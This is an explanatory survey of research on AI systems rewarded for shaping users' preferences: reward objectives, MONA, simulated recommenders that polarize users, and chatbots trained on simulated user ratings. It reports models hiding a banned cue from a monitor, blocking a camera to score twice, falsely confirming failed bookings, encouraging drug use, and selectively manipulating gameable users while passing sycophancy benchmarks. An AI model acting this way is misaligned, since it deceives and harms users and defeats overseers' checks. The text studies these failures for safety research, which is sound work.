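Natural-shifts reward allows for the fact that people change without any help from AI. It judges each step by the standards the person would probably have had by then if the system had done nothing:

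U_natural = the sum over t and θ of P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) × R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

Carroll and colleagues group path-specific objectives with this one. It avoids holding people to preferences they would have outgrown, but it doesn't help Derek. He would have stayed ambitious if left alone, so the objective still scores outcomes only by the preferences of his ambitious self. It also gives no weight to the standards of someone the system has helped become wiser than they would otherwise have been.

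Constrained real-time reward goes further and forbids influence outright. The system maximizes real-time reward, but only among policies that satisfy

P(ξ^θ | π) = P(ξ^θ | π_noop),

so that the person changes exactly as they would have without it. This protects both Bob and Derek. In most of the paper's examples, though, the only policy that passes is to do nothing. Because θ includes beliefs, a chatbot that tells someone when their train leaves has already broken the rule, if read strictly. Kanwal and Tran's cap on the total amount of change is a looser version of the same idea.

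With privileged reward, the developer picks one cognitive state, θ*, and uses its standards throughout:

U_privileged = the sum over t of R_θ*(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

The original Bob and the energetic Diana are natural choices. Another is a hypothetical version of the person who knows more and thinks more clearly, but nobody can ask that version for ratings. The objective is only as good as the version chosen, and choosing the ambitious Derek again leads to him becoming a poet.

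The last objective, ParetoUD, is Carroll and colleagues' own. The UD stands for unambiguous desirability. Write EU_θ(π) for the total reward that policy π can expect when a person in cognitive state θ judges every step. The policy has to satisfy

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ.

One objective allows only policies that every self the person could become would judge at least as good as having no system. Among these, the developer picks one that can't be improved by one self's standards without becoming worse by another's. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying undecided is worst, so the system may encourage either career.

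For Bob and Diana, ParetoUD permits only inaction. The condition covers every cognitive state that some policy could bring about, even states that only manipulation would produce. If a chatbot could turn a user into a conspiracy theorist, ParetoUD would rule out anything else it might do for the user that the conspiracy theorist would object to.

The table shows what the best policy over a multi-step horizon does to Bob, who starts in his natural state, and Derek, who starts out ambitious. Myopic reward counts only the current step, judged by the person's current standards.

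| Objective | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Converts him | Leaves him alone |
| Final reward | Converts him | Makes him a poet, then stops at the last step |
| Initial reward | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Natural-shifts reward | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Myopic reward | Leaves him alone | Makes him a poet |
| Constrained real-time reward | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
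| Privileged reward | Depends on the chosen self | Depends on the chosen self |
| ParetoUD | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

An AI that optimizes real-time reward spares Derek because the objective takes his misery into account, but it converts Bob because his new enthusiasm raises the reward. Only the two most restrictive objectives, or a privileged-self objective with a well-chosen self, lead the AI to spare both men.

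### Replacing later outcomes with an overseer's judgment

Myopic reward has a practical cost as well. A tutor trained on immediate ratings gets no credit for a hard exercise that pays off next week. *MONA*, whose full name is myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, keeps the one-step horizon but adds an overseer's forecast to the reward:

r_MONA(s, a) = r_I(s, a) + r_A(s, a).

Here r_I is the immediate reward, and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing the action's results. In the diagram, this removes every route from a reply to later ratings, and the overseer then credits the reply for the good effects they can foresee.

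The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same feedback. In the first, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training produced tests that were correct but so simple that poor code could pass. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests.

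In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application to leave out the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based only on the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to signal nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favorably and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion, and its later decisions followed those cues. With MONA, it scored about as well as is possible without knowing the nationality.

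In the third, a simulated agent on a grid was supposed to push one box into a hole in view of a camera. It learned to block the camera with one box so that it could score twice when trained with a longer horizon, but not with a horizon of one. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the published difference between the two methods in this setting.

All three tasks are small and artificial, and none involves a user whose preferences change. But they show that a model can learn to set up its own later reward even when each step gets separate feedback, and that shortening the horizon can prevent this. The protection disappears if the approval depends on outcomes. In the loan task, the researchers tried scoring each rewritten application by the result of a frozen model's decision on it, and the model being trained went back to hinting at nationality. A developer who scored a chatbot's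 reply by simulating the rest of the conversation and its ratings would risk the same problem.

If the user is the approver, a chatbot would gain nothing by making someone anxious today to get a thumbs-up tomorrow, but it could still win today's approval with flattery. *MONA* names sycophancy as a problem that the method can't solve. Users are also poorly placed to oversee a chatbot, since they judge a reply just after it has influenced them.

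People often recognize flattery later, so hindsight would help here. Liang and colleagues proposed in 2025 to reduce sycophancy by showing raters the simulated outcomes of a model's actions. The MONA researchers object that feedback based on outcomes makes multi-step strategies possible again. The two proposals guard against different dangers, sycophancy and multi-step strategies, and both arise when a chatbot talks to the same people every day.

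An outside approver solves only part of this, because the developer still has to ask the right question. If the question is how the user will rate the next turn, an accurate forecast will favor the reply that causes anxiety, just as training on the sum of both turns does. The MONA paper describes a similar failure in which traders in a prediction market notice the hidden nationality cue and correctly forecast a high reward. The approver needs to judge how the user will fare, which is harder to check than a thumbs-up.

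Even with a good approver, the model won't learn strategies whose value the approver can't see. The researchers' example is the 37th move of the second game between AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, and Lee Sedol, which experts took for a blunder and later called brilliant. When the researchers published the method in 2025, they advised against using it on the systems of the time and recommended better monitoring first.

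### Removing influence or only the bad kind

Farquhar and colleagues argue for removing the incentive altogether because the alternative, rewarding good influence, looks worse. It requires the developer to write down which preferences and beliefs users ought to have. There may be no defensible ranking of these, the developer may not be the right person to produce one, and building it into a product that millions of people use may be wrong in itself. The argument is strongest for political opinions, where few people would want a company to decide which way its chatbot nudges users.

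Carroll and colleagues reply that influence is the main point of some products. A pupil hires a tutor to learn something new, and a patient sees a therapist to feel or think differently. A tutoring system whose path-specific objective treats everything in the pupil's mind as delicate would score each lesson as if the pupil had learned nothing from it. An entertaining lesson that taught nothing would then score as well as an equally entertaining one that taught a great deal.

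One option is to protect only some parts of the pupil's mind. In their recommender simulation, Farquhar and colleagues treat users' preferences as delicate but let the system influence their loyalty to the service, arguing that a good service deserves loyal users. A tutoring company could likewise reward its system for improving the pupil's grasp of algebra, but not for increasing their attachment to the tutor. This requires much less than ranking preferences, but someone must still judge which changes are acceptable, and the answer depends on the product. For a companion chatbot, users' loyalty may be what needs protecting from the system's influence.

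Under MONA, the overseer makes that judgment case by case. A teacher acting as overseer could reward a confusing first lesson because they see what it prepares the pupil for, and refuse to reward one that makes the pupil feel helpless without the tutor.

Therapy is harder to divide up, because a therapist tries to change the same fears and beliefs that a manipulator would use. Consent in advance settles some cases. A patient who asks to lose a fear of flying wants the change beforehand and will probably be glad of it afterwards, so even ParetoUD could allow the treatment if no other self the system could produce would object. But Charlie, who endorses his unhealthy thoughts at the start, could veto the same kind of help.

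## Simulated recommender systems that changed their audiences

Researchers tested these ideas on recommender systems several years before they tested them on chatbots. Recommender systems choose the posts, videos or articles a person sees. The researchers used simulated users because a program stores these users' preferences as numbers, so it is possible to look up what a user wants at each moment, which nobody can do with a real person.

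Krueger and colleagues named the general phenomenon auto-induced distributional shift. Distributional shift is a change over time in the data a model receives, such as when a crash-prediction system trained in summer is used in snow. It is auto-induced when the system's own behavior causes the change. For example, a news feed can make readers more interested in the topics it shows. Such a shift can be useful, as when a collision warning makes drivers brake and prevents the predicted crash. It is a problem when a system meant to improve at predicting people becomes more accurate by making them easier to predict.

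### A learner that plays against its past self

Krueger and colleagues designed two unit tests to find out which training methods lead a learner to take such opportunities. The tests are tasks so simple that a learner should take the opportunity if its training method reveals it. One is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays each round against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
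|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Whatever the learner did in the previous round, defecting earns half a point more now, while cooperating adds a full point to the next round's reward. Cooperating forever earns 0 per round, and defecting forever earns −0.5. Cooperation resembles the reply that made the chatbot's user anxious, because it earns slightly less now but more later. The researchers trained the learner only on the current round's reward, so it should defect, and it fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

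Learners given ordinary training almost always passed the test. With population-based training, in which an outer loop replaces the worst learners with copies of the best, large populations often failed, especially when replacements were frequent. When the loop compares learners after several rounds, one explanation is that earlier cooperation has had time to raise scores. Learners also failed when the loop replaced them after every round. For this case, Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so it is receiving the benefit of that earlier move when the loop compares scores.

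They tested the two explanations separately. With a different outer loop, which maximized the total reward over the last few rounds, cooperation appeared only when the total covered more than one round. To test the second explanation, they used Q-learning with no outer loop. Q-learning tracks each action's average reward and usually picks the action with the higher average. A learner that usually repeats its last action mostly gets the reward of −0.5 that follows repeated defection or the reward of 0 that follows repeated cooperation, so its averages mix the effects of the current move and the previous one. In 10 of 30 runs, it cooperated most of the time, with both averages near −0.07.

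In those runs, the researchers gave the learner one invented memory of defecting and earning −0.5, and began the game as if the learner had just cooperated. Without these starting conditions, Q-learning always learned to defect.

The other unit test involves only prediction. The learner guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero on the next step. Learners given ordinary training again passed, while population-based training often produced learners that made worse guesses for the second number, which made the first number easier to predict on the next step.

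In both tests the incentive was already present, and an outer loop that engineers commonly use to tune training settings revealed it. So a developer can't conclude from a one-step objective alone that the trained system will ignore the future. *Scheming AIs* (2023) discusses these results and argues that developers would need to understand a training process in much greater detail to rule out an incentive that extends beyond the period the process is meant to optimize.

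### Moving learners between audiences

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping. They train several learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and move every learner to the next copy after each step. When a learner cooperates, the benefit raises the score of the next learner to enter that copy. With enough copies, no learner returns to benefit from its own cooperation before the outer loop compares scores and makes its next selection.

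This reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training in both unit tests, and no Q-learning run cooperated most of the time. It worked less well with only ten learners and a replacement after every round, when cooperation still reached 20% in some cases.

The researchers also tried it in a toy model of a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, a reader arrives, the recommender puts one type of article at the top, and the reader clicks on an article. The reader's type then becomes more interested in the topic at the top, and becomes more or less loyal to the site depending on how much that topic interested it. Loyal types visit more often. The recommender learns only to predict the next click, but its predictions can also improve because readers' interests become stronger or because unpredictable readers leave.

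Every recommender changed its audience, because the researchers had built these effects into the simulation. Population-based training made predictions accurate sooner, but the readership and its interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. Greater accuracy alone might explain the larger changes, so the researchers also compared systems at equal accuracy. Population-based training still produced more change than ordinary training above 60% accuracy, but less below that.

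Context swapping did not noticeably slow or reduce these changes. Krueger and colleagues think it is a poor fit for this setting because the copies of the readership grow different from each other, so what works for one no longer works for another. A developer who tried to protect chatbot users by passing each conversation between candidate models would have a similar problem, since users differ from the start.

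### Polarizing users before pleasing them

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, studied a news recommender designed to plan ahead and found that it learned different strategies for different users. They call it user tampering when a recommender changes users' opinions to get more engagement later. A system exploits the opportunity to tamper if its recommendations differ from those the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations couldn't change anyone's preferences.

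In one simulation, a Q-learning system makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns a point for every click. One simulated user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two kinds. Seeing articles from the opposing side makes partisan users more likely to click on their own side's articles, up to 75%. The researchers based this rule loosely on evidence that large amounts of opposing content can polarize people on social media.

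With left-wing users, the trained system went through three stages:

1. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed mainly centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leanings.
2. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked.
3. In the second half it showed mainly left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often.

For the user described above, each right-wing article gets 0.3 fewer expected clicks than a left-wing one. If enough right-wing articles push the user to the limit, every later left-wing article gets 0.35 more expected clicks than it would have at the start. The system did the reverse with right-wing users. It mostly recommended what centrists already liked, since the rule didn't affect them. It also used the three stages on partisan users who weren't in its training.

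This goes beyond catering, because for a quarter of the session the system shows people articles they don't want. Several rounds of retraining all led to this tampering strategy, even though it gained the system little. A simple comparison system, which recommended at random for the first ten steps and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. That system also polarized some users by accident, so its score doesn't show exactly how much a harmless recommender could earn.

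### Penalizing shifts in preferences

A developer would want to know about such effects before releasing a system. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposed a way to predict and penalize them. It came out two years before the DR-MDP paper and has the same lead author. In its simulation, a user's preferences and each item's content are represented as directions on a circle. An item scores 1 if it points the same way as the user's preferences, 0 if it is at a right angle to them, and −1 if it points the opposite way.

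The simulated users start with preferences near 130 degrees on a circle. They gradually adopt preferences that they expect their feed to satisfy, and they expect future feeds to resemble the current one, so a recommender can shift their preferences by repeatedly showing one kind of item. Users near 270 degrees choose more consistently than others, which lets a recommender get more reward from them. A system trained by reinforcement learning over a long horizon drove users strongly toward one region of the circle. A short-horizon system pushed them the same way, but less. With random recommendations, most users drifted toward a different region.

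Carroll and colleagues penalized the system when the items users chose scored higher by their current preferences than by two other sets of preferences. With equal weights, this amounts to maximizing

the sum over t of [r(x_t, u_t) + r(x_t, u_0) + r(x_t, u_t^random)].

Here x_t is the item the user chooses at step t, and r(x, u) is the score of item x under preferences u. The user's current preferences are u_t, their starting preferences are u_0, and u_t^random are the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. The DR-MDP paper later called the first term alone "real-time reward".

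The researchers first trained the systems directly on the simulated users, using the true rules by which those users changed. This is called oracle training. The table gives total scores for the items that users chose.

| Preferences used for scoring | Short-sighted, no penalty | Long-horizon, no penalty | Short-sighted, penalized | Long-horizon, penalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current, as influenced | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
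| Initial | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |

The unpenalized long-horizon system had the highest engagement of the four, scoring 7.49 by its users' current preferences. By their initial preferences, the same items scored −0.08, so the original users would have been indifferent to them on average. A company that measured only engagement would have chosen this system. The penalized long-horizon system scored 5.28 by current preferences and 6.21 by initial ones. Its users' preferences had still changed somewhat, but the items suited their initial preferences even better than their current ones.

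The penalty lowered engagement from 7.49 to 5.28. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but it is almost 30% and leaves the penalized system below even the unpenalized short-sighted one. The penalized system's higher scores in the lower two rows are unsurprising, since it trained on exactly those scores. The more useful finding is that a recommender could keep most of the engagement while showing people things they would have wanted at the start.

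A developer wouldn't know how real users' preferences change, so Carroll and colleagues trained a model to infer this from 7,500 records of simulated users' feeds and choices. The model guesses a user's next preferences and is trained so that these guesses predict what the user picks. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers let it choose a feed, sampled the user's choice from the model, added both to the history, and repeated this many times.

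Training against this learned model worked nearly as well. When tested on the true simulated users, the penalized long-horizon system scored 5.48 by current preferences and 5.61 by initial ones, while the unpenalized one scored 6.40 and −1.24. The learned model underestimated the harm done by the original unpenalized system, estimating its score by initial preferences at 1.28 when the true figure was −0.08, but it still ranked the penalized systems above the unpenalized ones. The method also requires the developer to specify how preferences lead to choices. A modest error in that specification had little effect on the forecasts, but a larger one made them worse.

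### From simulated users to real ones

In all three simulations, the researchers decided how users would change. Carroll and colleagues say that they chose a setting in which the incentive to shift preferences would lead a reinforcement learning system to do so. The experiments are good evidence that common objectives can reward changing users and that ordinary learning algorithms can learn to do it. They can't establish that real people change in the same way, or enough for a system to gain reward by changing them.

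Newer simulations replace the handwritten rules with language models that act as the users. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) gives each simulated user a persona, a memory and a step for reflecting on past experience. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 such users saw only action and horror films, and after more than 20 pages of recommendations they tended to rate those genres higher. No explicit formula raised the ratings, but a language model may be reproducing descriptions of people from its training data, and the paper calls for further validation.

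*Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) compares simulated users' behavior with the results of 55 real A/B tests of food recommendations. It notes that realism matters especially when developers use a simulator to train systems that influence users over time. Simulated users may pick plausible meals but still change in implausible ways. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) points out that field studies also have weaknesses, because platforms restrict them and they are usually short.

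Two sets of experiments with real people gave mixed results. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reported experiments on nearly 9,000 people using an imitation of YouTube. An earlier version, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum and colleagues, 2023), found that slanted recommendations changed which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but barely changed their political attitudes. Participants watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*, so the experiments don't show what months of such recommendations would do.

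In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 X users to the platform's algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithmic one moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, but had no significant effect on party identification or hostility between parties. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. The researchers suggest this is partly because people kept following the accounts it had led them to. An experiment that only removes a recommender can therefore miss changes the recommender has already caused.

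Engagement also rose by 0.14 standard deviations among those who switched to the algorithmic feed. The experiment doesn't show whether people used X more because their views had changed or because the feed showed them more engaging posts. Training on engagement would reward a recommender for changing people's views only if those changes made them use X more.

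## Language models trained on simulated users' ratings

A chatbot writes a new reply for each user, whereas a recommender system chooses among existing items, so training could lead a chatbot to forms of influence that its developer never thought of. To see whether this happens, Williams and colleagues trained chatbots on ratings from users simulated by other language models. The researchers didn't have to write formulas for how a user's preferences change, but they did have to tell the simulating models how to rate, and the results depend heavily on those instructions.

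### How the training worked

Most of the experiments started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that Meta had already trained to avoid harmful replies. Each round of training had four steps:

1. The current model talked with a new batch of simulated users.
2. A language model, told to take the user's point of view, rated each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The researchers gave a thumbs-up to the sixteenth of conversations with the best ratings and a thumbs-down to the sixteenth with the worst, and discarded the rest.
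4. They trained the model on the labeled conversations and began again with the updated version.

The raters didn't give the thumbs themselves because language models are very bad at following instructions to give feedback only now and then, as real users do. In most settings, the rater was another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In one setting, that model didn't behave realistically enough, so the researchers used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini instead.

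The training method in the fourth step was Kahneman-Tversky optimization, or KTO. It suits users' ratings of single replies, because it needs only a label, good or bad, for each one. For a reply *y* in a conversation *x*, it calculates

h = log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)),

which measures how much more likely the model is to write that reply than a fixed reference copy of the model is. Leaving out the weights that balance good and bad examples, the reply then has the value

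σ(β(h − z)) after a thumbs-up, or σ(β(z − h)) after a thumbs-down.

Here σ is the same S-shaped function that links a reward model's scores to annotators' choices, z measures how far the model has drifted overall from the reference copy, and β sets how quickly the curve flattens. Training maximizes the average value, which makes liked replies more likely and disliked ones less likely. Because the curve flattens, continuing to raise or lower the same reply's probability adds less and less value. The method is named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who found that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point and care less about each further gain.

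KTO applies each conversation's label to every reply in it. In a conversation with two rated turns, the first reply therefore gets credit for the second rating, which makes the horizon two. KTO is probably not essential to the results. Williams and colleagues first used a simpler method that trains only on the best conversations, and it led to similar behavior, but more slowly and less reliably.

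Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote about 128,000 starting prompts across 28 sub-environments, such as gambling, smoking and flight booking. No prompt came up twice in the same run, so the model being trained couldn't succeed by memorizing replies to particular people.

### Four settings

The sub-environments fall into four settings. In the first set of runs, every user was gameable, meaning harmful replies could lead them to give positive feedback.

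| Setting | Sub-environments | Rated replies per conversation | Mean rating before training | Mean rating after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 12 | 1 | 4.30 | 8.61 |
| Booking | 4 | 2 | 2.91 | 8.28 |
| Advice on actions | 8 | 2 | 8.35 | 9.50 |
| Politics | 4 | 1 | 6.76 | 9.62 |

Higher ratings alone don't show harm, so GPT-4o-mini also judged the replies for harm. The original model behaved well almost everywhere, apart from some of its advice on actions. Harmful replies appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme as it continued.

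In the therapy conversations, users describe a problem such as drinking, theft or violence, say they badly want to give in to it, and reward the chatbot for supporting them. After training, the model encouraged a chef who had survived a heroin overdose to take a small amount before a critic's visit. It praised a pharmacist's plan to sell medication from work to pay for lottery tickets, and added advice on not getting caught. In the political conversations, users ask questions whose wording reveals their views, and the model learned to agree with them strongly. When one user suggested that real change sometimes takes violence, it cited Stalin as an example of effective leadership.

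Both of these are catering, which was enough to produce the worst replies in the paper. The conversation ends after one rated reply and no simulated user comes back, so the model can't gain anything by changing them. The prompts describe many of the gameable therapy users as gullible, but Williams and colleagues point out that these users don't rate in a gullible way. They consistently reward support for what they were already leaning toward, and nobody talks them into liking it. The researchers therefore call this "feedback gaming", and think "tampering" is a better word for manipulation that changes someone's preferences or values more deeply.

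In the advice setting, a reply can change later feedback. The user is undecided about something harmful, such as gambling for the first time. After the chatbot's first reply, a language model estimates the probability that the user goes ahead, and the simulation uses that probability to decide at random whether they do. Users who go ahead have a good experience, which can raise their rating of the next reply. One simulated user with an organ transplant wondered about skipping a dose of anti-rejection medication. The trained chatbot suggested taking a break. The user stopped the medication and came back delighted, and the chatbot congratulated them.

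This works like the example of the chatbot that made its user anxious. The first reply leads to an action, the action leaves the user in a better mood, and the next rating goes up. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks of harmful actions, and many more users went ahead with them. It's less clear that the later rating caused this, because users may also have preferred an encouraging first reply when they read it. Training the same model on the first rating alone would distinguish between the two explanations.

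The booking setting is harder to classify. The chatbot tries to reserve a table, a flight or a ticket, and the booking tool always returns an error that the user can't see. Users tend to mark the chatbot down when it mentions the error. The model learned three ways of avoiding this:

- It told users that the booking had gone through.
- It raised doubts about whether they really wanted to go.
- It carried on asking for details as if it had never tried to book.

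A false confirmation gets a good rating by giving the user a welcome but false belief. The same user would have rated it badly if they had seen the error. A real user would discover the error on arriving at the restaurant, long after giving the thumbs-up. Raising doubts is closer to shaping, since it may change what the user wants.

Some of these habits carried over to settings a model hadn't trained in. The advice model got a mean rating of 7.68 from booking users, compared with 2.91 for the original model, because it had learned to tell them that their bookings had succeeded. The therapy model got 9.56 from political users, almost as high as the model trained on politics. The politics model's habits didn't carry over to therapy, where it got only 4.54 from gameable users.

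The researchers repeated the training on Google's Gemma-2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters to check that the results weren't specific to one model. Problematic behavior rose significantly in these models too, although the researchers had spent less time tuning the training for them. Even the largest is far less capable than the leading chatbots of 2026. A more capable model might retain more of its safety training, or might be better at finding replies that win approval.

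### Finding the users who reward harm

Williams and colleagues accept that few real people would give a chatbot positive feedback for encouraging them to take heroin, and they expect that many people in a therapy-like conversation would prefer a difficult truth. The important question is how training changes a model when only a small minority of users give feedback that can be gamed.

In an invented example, 2% of users are gameable. They approve of honest replies 20% of the time and harmful ones 90% of the time. The other 98% approve of honest replies 80% of the time and harmful ones 10% of the time. A chatbot that is always honest gets an average approval of

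0.02 × 0.2 + 0.98 × 0.8 = 0.788.

The same sum for the other policies gives the following figures.

| Policy | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Honest to everyone | 0.788 |
| Harmful to everyone | 0.116 |
| Harmful only to gameable users | 0.802 |

The policy that earns the highest ratings treats 1 user in 50 harmfully, though treating every user that way would sharply lower ratings. It scores 1.4 percentage points higher than an honest policy, a gain that a developer could easily mistake for an ordinary improvement.

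But the model must be able to tell the two groups apart. Suppose a user is gameable with probability p, given what the model has seen. An honest reply then gets an average approval of 0.8 − 0.6p and a harmful one gets 0.1 + 0.8p, so the harmful reply does better only if p is above one half. When 2% of users are gameable, a clue has to be more than 49 times as common among them as among everyone else to raise p above one half.

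In therapy talk, the researchers gave the chatbot a very clear clue about which users were gameable. The chatbot sees notes about each user, similar to the memory features of commercial chatbots. The notes describe gameable users as overly dependent on the chatbot or easily convinced by it, and other users as independent. The raters had different instructions for the two groups, so the independent users rewarded replies that were compassionate but set limits. This table shows how each group rated three versions of the model.

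| Model | Mean rating from gameable users | Mean rating from other users |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 4.30 | 6.79 |
| Trained with only gameable users | 8.61 | 1.42 |
| Trained with 2% gameable users | 6.50 | 7.14 |

The model trained only on gameable users became useless to everyone else. When gameable users made up 2% of the population, training raised the ratings from both groups. The gameable users' ratings rose only about half as much as when the model was trained on them alone, but according to Williams and colleagues, the amount of harmful behavior toward them was almost the same whatever their share of the population.

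The researchers also tested the 2% model on a restaurant owner who shouts at his staff and his wife and doesn't know how to stop. They gave the model two versions with the same message from him, changing only the character traits in the notes. When the notes described him as receptive to feedback, the model suggested exploring the causes of his anger. When they described him as susceptible to the chatbot's suggestions, it told him that his staff were weak and that he should shout at them more.

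A developer who looked only at average ratings would have little reason to worry. If 2% of users are gameable, the ratings in the table average 6.74 before training and 7.13 after. Only about a ninth of that gain comes from the gameable users, and the rest comes from replies that ordinary users rated higher.

Follow-up experiments made the clue less obvious. In one, the notes mentioned only whether the user liked red or blue, and the model learned that users who liked red were gameable. It learned this faster than it had learned to target users described as gullible. Other experiments had no notes, so the model had to rely on differences in the users' messages. When these were subtle, it struggled in one-turn conversations but did better with two turns, because the second included the user's response to its first reply. When the opening messages were identical, 75% of its conversations with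 gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users.

Half of the users in these follow-ups were gameable, which makes a weak clue more useful for targeting them. A clue found in 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others raises p to about 79% if half of all users are gameable, but only to about 7% if 2% are. At 7%, honesty toward everyone would be the best policy under the approval rates in the invented example. Targeting a very small group therefore requires much better information about users than some of these tests provided.

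Real chatbots may have that information. The notes partly stand in for what a model could work out about someone over a very long conversation, and Williams and colleagues cite evidence that language models are good at inferring personal traits from text. They also argue that the number of gameable examples probably matters more than their percentage of the training data, just as a model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up less than 5% of its data. Even a tiny fraction of a popular chatbot's users would provide many ratings.

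The way developers select examples can also give a small group of users extra weight. Suppose a developer ranks all conversations together by rating and keeps the top 6.25% as positive examples. If gameable users give the highest ratings whenever the chatbot encourages them, a group that makes up 2% of users could supply almost a third of those examples.

In computer security, a backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave. The usual worry is that an attacker has planted it, but here ordinary training on ratings created one. Williams and colleagues suggest that users could train a model, on purpose or by accident, to behave harmfully only toward people who share their profile.

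### Safety data and filters

To try to keep the benefits of user feedback while removing the harm, the researchers first mixed safety data into each round of training. The data came from two public collections of judgments about which replies are more helpful or less harmful. This reduced harm slightly in some settings but barely helped in therapy conversations, even when safety data made up most of the mix (up to 75%).

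They then had GPT-4o-mini check the conversations before training. They tried four kinds of filter:

- A general instruction to identify harmful behavior, with harmful conversations discarded.
- The same, with a written set of principles to judge by.
- A harm score from 1 to 5, with anything above 2 discarded.
- The general instruction again, with the harmful conversations used as thumbs-down examples.

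Filtering often reduced harm but didn't eliminate it, and no version was clearly the best. The scoring filter and the thumbs-down filter each had advantages, but using them together didn't provide the combined advantages of both.

In therapy talk and politics, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to be harmful. Suppose one reply tells a smoker that quitting is hard but worth it, and another tells him only that quitting is hard. Neither is harmful enough to remove, and a smoker who wants permission to keep smoking prefers the second. Training on that preference makes the model more indulgent in general, including in ways that the filter would have rejected. In therapy talk, the filter eventually removed almost every conversation, but the remaining ones still rewarded indulgence.

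Williams and colleagues warn more generally that removing every harmful example from training data may not be enough if people consistently prefer the slightly worse examples among the acceptable ones. Checking a whole collection for such a trend is much harder than checking individual examples for harm. Filtering replies while the chatbot is in use seems more promising in these two settings, since the same judge caught most of the harmful replies.

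In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed much of the harm. For bookings, it had access to the failed tool call, and its instructions listed hiding errors from users as an example of deception. It caught the false confirmations, and the model stopped giving them. Instead, the model learned to talk users out of booking. One user wanted a weekend pass to a film festival but worried about reading so many subtitles. After the booking failed, the model agreed that subtitles can be tiring and suggested trying a short film first.

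This is better for the user in one way, because they won't turn up without a ticket. But a user who receives a false confirmation eventually discovers it, while one put off by a remark about subtitles may never suspect that a broken booking tool led to the remark. In the talk *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, Carroll (2024) compared the problem to whack-a-mole. If a developer blocks one form of manipulation but leaves the incentive in place, another form may appear that is harder to notice.

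After the talk, someone asked whether a developer could identify the gameable users and leave out their ratings. Carroll thought this might work, because the model's reasoning sometimes named the traits that made a user gameable, but he hadn't worked out an answer. Leaving out ratings wouldn't help in the booking setting, where every user is gameable because none of them can see the error.

### Benchmarks and written reasoning

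The researchers ran three standard tests that a developer might use to try to catch such a model before release, two for sycophancy and one for toxic language. The first sycophancy test measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions changes when the user suggests an answer. The second measures whether its feedback on a poem, argument or solution depends on the user's opinion of it or on who wrote it. The toxicity score is the chance that at least one of 25 attempts to finish a sentence is toxic. Higher scores are worse on all three.

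| Model | Sycophancy in answers | Sycophancy in feedback | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Therapy talk | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Therapy talk, 2% gameable users | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Therapy talk with safety data | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| Booking | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.12 |
| Politics | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Advice on actions | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.10 |

The tests detected some of the change in the therapy and politics models whose users were all gameable, but missed it in the model that targeted 2% of users, which scored slightly better than the original. The therapy model trained with safety data scored better than the original on all three tests, so a developer relying on them would have concluded that the safety data worked, when it had barely reduced the model's harmful behavior toward users.

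One reader of the researchers' forum post suggested giving the model a gameable user's notes during the test. Williams and colleagues guessed that this would make the model's answers much more sycophantic and toxic. They thought running such tests on every user's stored notes would be affordable and would catch some, but not all, of the harmful behavior. An outside tester would have to guess which kinds of notes to try, whereas the developer can take them from the training data.

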